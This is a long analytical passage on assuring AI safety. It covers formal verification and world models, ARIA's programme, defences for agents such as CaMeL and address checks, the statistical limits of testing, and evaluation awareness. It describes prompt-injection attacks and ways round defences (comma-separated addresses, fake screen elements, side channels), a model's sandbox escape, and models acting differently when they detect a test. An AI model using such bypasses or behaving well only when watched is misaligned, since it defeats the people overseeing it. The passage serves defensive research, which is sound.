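| Verifier | Checks the system against the specification, using the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

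Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 and above strong enough. Larch's twenty practice networks would be at about level 2, which means a standard set of tests. The group argues against relying on tests because testers can miss a serious flaw. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its protections within a day. The group takes civil engineering as its model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling more clearly than proof, since bridge engineers also rely on measurement and generous safety margins.

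An imaginary insulin pump shows how the three components fit together. An AI system proposes each dose, and a separate program, the verifier, has to approve it. In the world model, the blood sugar sensor is accurate to within 0.5 millimoles per litre, and each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 4. If the sensor reads 9, the true level could be as low as 8.5, and a dose of d units could lower it by up to 3d. The verifier therefore approves a dose only if 8.5 − 3d is at least 4, which means at most 1.5 units.

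The program has proved something about the dose without examining the AI system, so the guarantee would be the same even if the system had a trillion parameters that nobody understood. Proving things about individual outputs therefore works for systems too large for the contest's verifiers, but the guarantee depends entirely on whether the world model and the specification are correct.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

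Critics have concentrated on those two components. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by at least one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that the approach deserves serious investment but does not claim that it will succeed. Many of the objections it answers come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A guarantee can therefore hold only for a simplified picture of the world. His examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

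A world model has to be sound, but it does not have to be exact. It can give a range that is certain to contain the true value, as interval bounds do for a network's output. The insulin pump's model contains no biology, only the claim that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3. If that claim is true, the guarantee holds even if we know little about the patient's cells.

This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to justify the range. Suppose a patient has just been for a long run, and a unit now lowers her blood sugar by 4. A dose of 1.5 units could take her from 8.5 to 2.5, even though the proof contains no mistake. The designers could widen the range to between 1 and 4, and the largest approved dose would fall to about 1.1 units. Doctors have measurements from many patients to help them decide how wide the range for insulin must be, but nobody knows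 what range would be safe to assume for a chatbot answer's effect on its reader. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways a person might behave and proving the specification for each one. If the list has to include everything a criminal might do with an answer about network security, the verifier will approve very few answers.

The defenders also point to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three imaginary springs, and the robot beat most human players. This is good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but weaker evidence for guarantees, since the essay notes that the springs had no certified limit on their error.

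Another argument in the 2024 paper is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. An attack could therefore become feasible long before verification does.

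The paper's best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The estimate of twenty gangs a year in Larch's risk calculation would be one such assumption. A verifier could confirm the arithmetic based on it, but not the estimate itself.

### Unknown starting points and short horizons

Even with a perfect set of rules, no one can predict what will happen without knowing the initial conditions. Dickson argues that nobody can measure the relevant parts of the world in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument in a footnote, noting that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

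The published reply is that a model needs complete data only if it makes exact predictions. The pump supports this, because poor measurements make it more cautious without making it unsafe. If the sensor is accurate to within 2 instead of 0.5, a reading of 9 means the true level is at least 7, and the verifier approves at most 1 unit. But if the sensor could be wrong by 5, the true level might already be 4, and the verifier could not approve any insulin.

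The reply is therefore strong when an unknown quantity lies within a known range, as blood sugar does, but much weaker when the unknown is a yes-or-no fact with a large effect. For example, whether a command from Larch's programming agent is harmless might depend on whether one old hospital server still runs software with a particular flaw. Anyone building a careful model would have to assume that it does, and that there are many other servers like it.

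Dickson also expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a pump that gives a dose every hour, with an ε of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 98% for a day and 49% for a month.

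The defenders acknowledge that how long a guarantee can last is an open question, but they argue that short ones can still be valuable. A system could run for a fixed period and then shut down unless the verifier approved it again. Alternatively, the verifier could check only that a simple backup controller could still restore safety after the next step or two. A monitor could also compare events with the model's predictions and switch to the backup when they diverged. These measures suit an insulin pump that gets a new sensor reading every hour. However, the assumed effect of insulin could still be wrong, and a monitor that detects blood sugar falling too fast cannot reverse a dose already given. A monitor would also act too late if a language model had already given someone instructions for making a weapon.

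Some of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes several weaker kinds of proof, such as one that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A framework with a stated risk tolerance could use such a limit directly, but the limit would still depend on the world model, so it would not answer the objection about modelling.

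### Who can specify harm?

The pump meets its specification if it never gives any insulin. It would never push the patient's blood sugar below 4, but her blood sugar would rise until it killed her. The designers can fix this by adding an upper limit of, say, 12. But with the sensor that could be wrong by 5, a reading of 9 means the true level could be anywhere from 4 to 14. At 4, any insulin would break the lower limit, while at 14 the pump must give some to meet the upper limit. No dose provably satisfies both limits, so somebody has to decide which danger matters more.

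Harm is much harder to define for a general-purpose assistant. Dickson doubts that anyone can define it precisely enough for a proof to be trustworthy, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe much of the problem themselves. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Designers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. If designers choose a substitute that is easier to measure, a powerful system may satisfy the substitute while still causing the harm, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

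The proposal describes several ways to obtain a specification. One is to learn it from human choices, but the proposal acknowledges that even unlimited data usually fits more than one account of what people want, and that the learned result is hard to inspect. Another is to specify the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to define. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correctly recognised pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much clearer. The proposal also predicts that AI systems will help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

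Their most convincing answer is to prove something narrower, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson considers the problem of deciding whether any given DNA sequence could harm people, which he thinks would require simulating a human body for years. A synthesiser that refuses everything on a list of known pathogens needs no such simulation, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The two sides are largely answering different questions, and both answers seem right.

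Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need formal specifications, but this is less true of testing. A verifier can check only what someone has specified, while an assessor who reads a hundred of Larch's answers can recognise step-by-step instructions for an attack without having defined harm in advance for every possible answer. She may miss things, and a second assessor may disagree with her, but she can respond to a kind of harm that nobody foresaw.

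This limits what a proof could contribute to the frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, which is precise enough to apply after a disaster. But proving in advance that a model's answers will not contribute to a disaster would require a world model that connects those answers to deaths, and neither the paper nor the defence of it provides one.

### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body, has funded an attempt to put these ideas into practice. The programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million in backing, according to its web page. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people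 expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but redirected the money to software tools. It also cancelled the second round of planned work on physical applications. ARIA had hoped to show that releasing AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than offering a general-purpose chatbot, but it concluded that events had disproved its assumption that companies might not make risky AI openly available.

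The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, with cybersecurity as the first application. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its immediate focus has therefore moved from guaranteeing what an AI system will do in the world to guaranteeing the programs it writes, which are much easier to specify.

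Proofs about neural networks remain part of the plan. Ammann accepts that directly proving a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be feasible. She places more hope in certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns something like a height to every state of a system. If the height falls at every step, the system must settle towards the bottom. An AI system can search for the function, and a small trusted program can check it. The 2026 verification contest included problems of this kind for a simulated drone, with a network of only 275 parameters.

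Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, people will have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. She adds that anyone who receives a proof or a test result needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question and not a different one.

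## Which parts of a deployed system can be proved or checked today?

Ordinary software surrounds every deployed model, much as a small program stood between the AI system and the patient in the insulin pump. This software passes text to the model, runs the tools the model requests and controls which files the model can open. Programmers write it for a known purpose in languages with exact rules, so they can often prove things about it that nobody can prove about the model.

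### An agent that may write only to approved addresses

Suppose a law firm gives a reasoning system access to its inbox and lets it send mail. The firm wants this agent to write only to the addresses on a list, A, of its staff and current clients. The model cannot send mail by itself. It writes a request, send(r, m), with a recipient r and a message m, and other software carries the request out. The firm can therefore state its rule in terms of requests:

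> For every call send(r, m) that reaches the mail server, r is in A.

To enforce the rule, the firm puts a short program between the model and the mail server. This check passes the call on if r is on the list and blocks it otherwise.

The proof has two steps. First, the mail server accepts calls only from the check. Second, the check passes a call on only if r is in A. Therefore every message goes to an address in A. Neither step depends on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker controls it. The proof also still holds when the law firm replaces its model, whereas the testers had to start again with each new version of Larch.

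The rule does not restrict m, so the agent could still send a client false legal advice or another client's secrets. If it had a web browser, it could also get around the rule by pasting a document into an online form, because that would not be a send call.

A stricter rule can protect the secrets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which every document has a label listing the people who may read it. A message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything in it. When the agent combines documents, the software labels the result with only the people who may read all of the sources. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an invoice, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. These labels cannot stop false advice, because whether advice is correct does not depend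 on who may read it.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A stranger could still take control of the agent through prompt injection, by sending the firm an email that contains instructions for it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this is possible because the model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's text in one stream, and there is no known way to make it reliably obey only the user's instructions. Developers can train filters to recognise such attacks, but Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of them useless, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

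In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans what to do. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, builds on this design.

Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to send Ben the document he requested at their last meeting. Ben's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Without seeing the notes, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model extract the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it. An interpreter runs this program line by line. It stores the extracted address without showing it to the privileged model, and tags it with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary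 code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

The privileged model wrote the program without reading the notes, so an attacker who has tampered with the notes cannot add a step to the program. With the two models alone, the attacker could still substitute his own address for Ben's. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can block the message or ask the lawyer to approve it.

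The attacker can still change values in ways that the policy allows. For example, he could alter the document's name so that Ben receives a different document that Ben is also allowed to read. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL also trusts the user's request, even if the user copied it from a stranger, and allows leaks through side channels. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. They also recommend formally verifying the interpreter, since the evidence for CaMeL came from benchmark results and a sound design.

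### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% compared with undefended agents, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of undefended agents. The lowest figure comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system. In its adapted run of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 59 for the rival system. The adaptation may account for part of CaMeL's low score, and the SecureClaw team had an interest in showing that its own system did better.

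Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure how much a defence hinders an agent. Companies seldom let an undefended agent take important actions alone, so a person has to approve each one. The benchmark leaves out these approvals when scoring undefended agents, but tests defended agents without human help. When the group counted approvals, a basic defence with labels needed up to 1.5 times fewer of them and completed just as many tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning and can ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each action separately. This also helps with Willison's concern that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading.

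Some tasks conflict with CaMeL's design. If a lawyer tells the agent to "do what Carla asks in her email", the plan depends on text that the planner is not allowed to see. FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced, lets the planner read such text but then restricts what the agent can do. Benchmarks may understate how common these tasks are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks, and the one that had completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo completed 53% of these.

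Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking lose more performance under this approach. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The guarantee was also weaker. An attacker could not add a step, but could draw a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a branch meant for real ones. Policies are also harder to apply to clicks than to an action like send, where a policy can check the recipient, because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

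A company also cannot assume that several protected agents will be safe together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that give one another tasks. The first agent treats a stranger's text as data, but may include it in its request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions. Attacks on these groups of agents succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Although the rate was low, these successes show that the guarantee had failed. The paper's solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the measured rate to zero.

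### Rules about a whole sequence of actions

The law firm's check looks at one call at a time, but many office rules are about order, such as "never send a contract before a partner has approved it". To enforce this rule, the check has to keep a record of the agent's actions and allow a call only if the record would still satisfy the rule with that call added. An empty record satisfies the rule, and a record that satisfies it still does after each permitted call, so the rule holds after any number of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves for its own system that permitted calls never break the rule. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a single question for an automatic solver, which is possible because a record is always finite.

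Blocking calls cannot enforce a rule like "answer every complaint before finishing", since an agent that does nothing breaks it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, deal with such rules by checking CaMeL's program before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and passes this to a model checker, a program that examines every path. One of their rules is nearly the same as the law firm's:

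> AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", and the arrow means "only if". When a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planner tries to repair the program. The diagram allows a loop to run any number of times, so the software may reject some safe plans.

Even a complete plan cannot ensure that the mail server is working. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore separates a rule's assumptions about the environment from the agent's obligations. The law firm could then promise that the agent will answer every complaint as long as the server accepts mail. After a failure, an investigator could tell whether the agent or the server was at fault.

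The rules themselves can also contain errors. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model translates a company's policies and tool descriptions into formal rules, which are then validated. The system will enforce any error that validation misses. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that attackers may also be able to write to the record. If the law firm treats an email containing the word "approved" as a partner's approval, a stranger can fake that approval by sending such an email. It would be safer to accept approvals only through a separate program that requires the partner's password.

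### Checking an answer instead of its author

Sometimes an assessor can check a model's answer without supervising how the model produced it. For example, Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a small program called the kernel that checks whether each step in a theorem's proof follows from the steps before it. An assessor who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting its author.

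OpenAI used Lean in two large releases in 2026. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each of the ten results. According to Quartz (2026), these files did not contain the word "sorry", which marks an unproved step. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean catches this kind of error because the next step no longer follows.

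A Lean proof certifies the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from what a reader expects. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A mathematician still has to confirm that the definitions and the final statement match the manuscript's claims, but can skip the hundreds of lines of proof between them. She must also judge whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean does not check.

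Checking the proof verifies nothing about the model that wrote it, since a model could write valid proofs and still give dangerous medical advice. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, but the Lean files contain no information about the ones it failed to solve.

This independence from the author is also Lean's great advantage for an outside assessor. Nobody outside OpenAI can use the model, but anyone can download a Lean file and run the kernel on it. If a manuscript has no Lean file, an expert has to spend time checking it. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), this was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group has asked laboratories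 to stop testing advanced problems on private models that mathematicians cannot use.

The same method works for software. The law firm could ask an untrusted model to write the address check together with a proof that it obeys the rule. If the kernel accepts the proof and the rule is the right one, it doesn't matter who wrote the code. But a kernel can't check legal advice, which has no formal statement.

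### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product that applies formal logic to ordinary language. AWS announced a trial version in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. But according to the documentation, the product only checks the response against policies that the customer defines.

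A customer starts with a document such as a staff handbook. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, the product creates formal rules from the document, and the customer then tests and corrects them. Take an airline that refunds passengers whose flights are more than three hours late. The formal rule might be:

> refund is due if delay > 3

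A chatbot tells a passenger, "Your flight landed four hours late, so you can claim a refund." To check this answer, software has to convert it into the values "delay = 4" and "refund is due". A solver can then prove that the second follows from the first under the refund rule.

Errors can arise in translating the handbook into rules or the facts of a case into values. If the handbook excludes storm delays on another page and that exception was left out of the rule, the solver will approve refunds that the airline does not owe. If the airline counts delay from departure and the plane left only two hours late, the value of 4 is wrong, although the solver has made no mistake. Vague language is another problem, because a promise to pay "reasonable" hotel costs has no obvious formal version. A post about the product, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows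 with automated reasoning checks* (2025), acknowledges that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions.

The product's advertised accuracy points to the same limit. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance". A sound proof has no error rate, so the 99% must measure the whole process, including the translation. AWS repeated the figure in June 2026. If it held for an airline whose chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, the product would misjudge about a hundred of them, and the airline would need to know how many of those were wrong answers that the product had approved. The product may still be very useful, since it can show staff which rule an answer breaks. But customers should judge the translation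 as they would any other tested software, and use the word "proof" only for the checking that follows it.

### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software also depends on things outside its proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs of correctness and kept copies of data on several servers.

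| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make an incorrect program pass |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, although the group searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so verification had worked very well where the developers had applied it. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the one with the least unverified code had no bugs in its connecting code.

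One bug resembles prompt injection. A server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but let clients put these characters inside a command, so a client could send what looked like one command and have the server carry out several.

The law firm's check could fail in the same way. Suppose a programmer implements "r is in A" by testing whether r ends with an approved address, and the agent asks to write to "eve@elsewhere.example,anna@firm.example". The string ends with an approved address, so the check passes the call on, but the mail server treats the comma as a separator and sends the message to both people. The two-step proof is correct for a check that compares whole addresses, but this one compares only endings. The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the outside world. OpenAI's testers relied on a similar assumption about the sandbox that their model escaped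 in July 2026.

These assumptions are few enough to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that concentrates on the boundary between verified and unverified code, for example by duplicating network packets and simulating operating system errors. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They also tested specifications by deliberately breaking a program and running the verifier again. When they changed seven lines of one system so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, the proof still passed, which revealed the gap in its specification. An outside assessor could test the law firm's specification the same way, by removing the comparison with the list and running the verifier again. If the proof still passed, that would show that the specification doesn't require the comparison.

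## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

The law firm can prove that its agent writes only to approved addresses, but it can't prove that the advice in the agent's messages is correct. To learn how often that advice is wrong, the firm must ask the agent many questions and count the mistakes. Larch's developer has the same problem with its filter, which must stop at least 99.8% of attack requests. No number of tests can show that such a system never fails, but tests can put an upper limit on how often it does.

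### The limit after a clean test

Let p be the chance that a system fails on a single request. If the test requests are independent and come from the same mix as real ones, the system passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians usually take as their limit the value of p at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

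> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

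A system that has passed 3,000 trials may still fail 10,000 times in ten million requests, or it may never fail. The test cannot distinguish the two cases.

The 95% describes the method, and means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit would pass fewer than one test in twenty. A company that ran twenty separate tests and published only the best result would lose this protection, because a system exactly at the limit has a 64% chance of passing at least one of them. This is another reason to fix the number of tests, as well as the method, before anyone sees a result.

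The permitted failure rate for Larch's filter is 0.2%. To support the claim that the filter meets this limit, the testers need it to stop 1,497 attack requests in a row. One failure doesn't necessarily mean the filter is too weak, but the testers then need about 2,370 requests in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

These figures hold only if the testers notice every failure. A person can't read thousands of long answers carefully, so developers often use another model as a grader. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a clean test of 3,000 trials limits the rate of failures the grader would catch to 0.1%. The limit on all failures is then 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%, which is 12,500 in ten million requests. Somebody also has to measure the grader's catch rate, for example by planting known failures among the answers. The correction works only if the grader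 misses failures at random. If the law firm's grader never recognises wrong advice about tax, the test puts no limit on how often such advice occurs.

Small risks add up over an agent's long task, as they did over the insulin pump's hourly doses. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent steps is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. To lower the failure rate for the whole task to 0.1%, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 200,000 steps. Showing this would take about 600,000 steps without a failure, which is the number in 3,000 complete tasks, so counting steps instead of tasks saves no testing. An agent may notice and correct some of its errors, which would make 18% too high, but an early mistake may also cause later ones.

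### What safety engineers demand

Industries that use computers to prevent accidents have had to decide how rare a failure must be. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours. At the highest level, a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a reactor, must instead fail fewer than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

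The standard sets the second target for systems that have to act no more than once a year. The target looks achievable for a language model's filter, because 30,000 trials without a failure would support it, but a filter that receives millions of requests is closer to continuous use. For continuous use, a claim at the highest level would require 300 million hours (about 34,000 years) without a dangerous failure.

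The comparison is harsh because most filter failures hurt nobody. A fairer one uses the rate of accidents. Larch's developer will accept a one in a hundred chance per year that a gang uses Larch to shut down a hospital network. That is about one attack in 877,000 hours, which meets only the lowest of the four levels. Demonstrating that rate by observation alone would still take about 300 years without an attack. The developer therefore has to test the filter, estimate the number of gangs, and calculate the risk from both.

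The standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies, about as many as testers of such expensive systems could usually afford, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

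Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten testing enough. The two NASA researchers used data from six programs to project how reliability would improve with each repair. Finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain each cause so few failures that removing one barely improves reliability. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to build up again.

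Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without a failure. If the observer had no earlier reason for confidence, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in a thousand that it will last another million. To be more confident than this, an observer needs some other good reason to trust the program.

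Such reasons are hard to find for software. Engineers can design a bridge to carry more than its expected load, but few programs have a single load for which developers can add a similar margin. A developer's good record helps only a little. If each product either meets the target or misses it, and nothing else is known, the chance of another success after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company with nine safe models would have a 91% chance that its tenth is safe, and only if the tenth resembled the other nine. Several independently written programs that check one another are more reliable than one, but less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A company's own models may likewise share failures with the new model they grade.

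AI developers have a big advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993 because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for users to send requests. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Running three million trials of a language model is expensive but possible. It is harder to make those trials resemble three million requests from real users.

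### When the test differs from use

A statistical limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The uses of a general-purpose assistant vary much more than those of an operating system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit group, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results vary more when assessors move from a single model to a whole system or several agents.

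A test that differs from real use may overstate the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks that the company built from conversations its earlier models had handled badly. Failure rates on these benchmarks are much higher than in ordinary traffic. The rates are useful for comparing models, but multiplying them by the number of users would overestimate failures in real use.

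Attackers also break the assumption of independence. Someone who fails to get past Larch's filter can change the request and try again, and someone who succeeds can tell others. Once a method is public, it may appear in thousands of requests, even though no tester's sample contained it. The 0.1% figure would then be badly wrong for this month's requests, even if it was correct for last month's.

Whenever Larch's weights or instructions change, the count of clean trials starts again. The developer may reasonably believe that a small update left most behaviour unchanged, but that belief is based on knowledge of the update, not on the 3,000 trials.

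OpenAI tried to bring the test closer to real use by taking 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming tool, and having GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each one. Another model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and level 4 covers actions that form part of a larger harmful plan.

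Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Neither received a level 4 flag. If the 54,218 tasks were independent, the formula would put the rate of level 4 flags below about one in 18,000, or about 550 in ten million tasks. That limit holds only for tasks like those of OpenAI's employees, and only if the monitor would have recognised level 4 behaviour. The comparison between the models is stronger evidence, because any fault in the simulation affected both.

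Six days after the release, OpenAI added a sentence to the card's change log acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

A reasoning system, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It can make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, or more dangerous than it is, if the model takes risks because it treats the scenario as fictional.

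Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. For each model, the group used a small part of the records to choose, from twenty questions, up to five that best revealed this ability.

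The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The twelve models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. A further study of six models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)*, found that their internal signals also differ between prompts from tests and from real use.

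Li and colleagues treat the score as closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what the models notice unprompted, because the models had been told what to look for. That interpretation also depends on the models answering honestly. In the real conversations, about 11% of the variation in the ratings was explained by which company's model had written the replies, so some comparisons between models partly reflected writing style. The group corrected for part of this effect.

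Other researchers check whether models show awareness of being tested without being asked about it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, counted how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal signals, and a judge then decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

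| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high effort | Stated in written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high effort | Stated in written reasoning | 41.1% |
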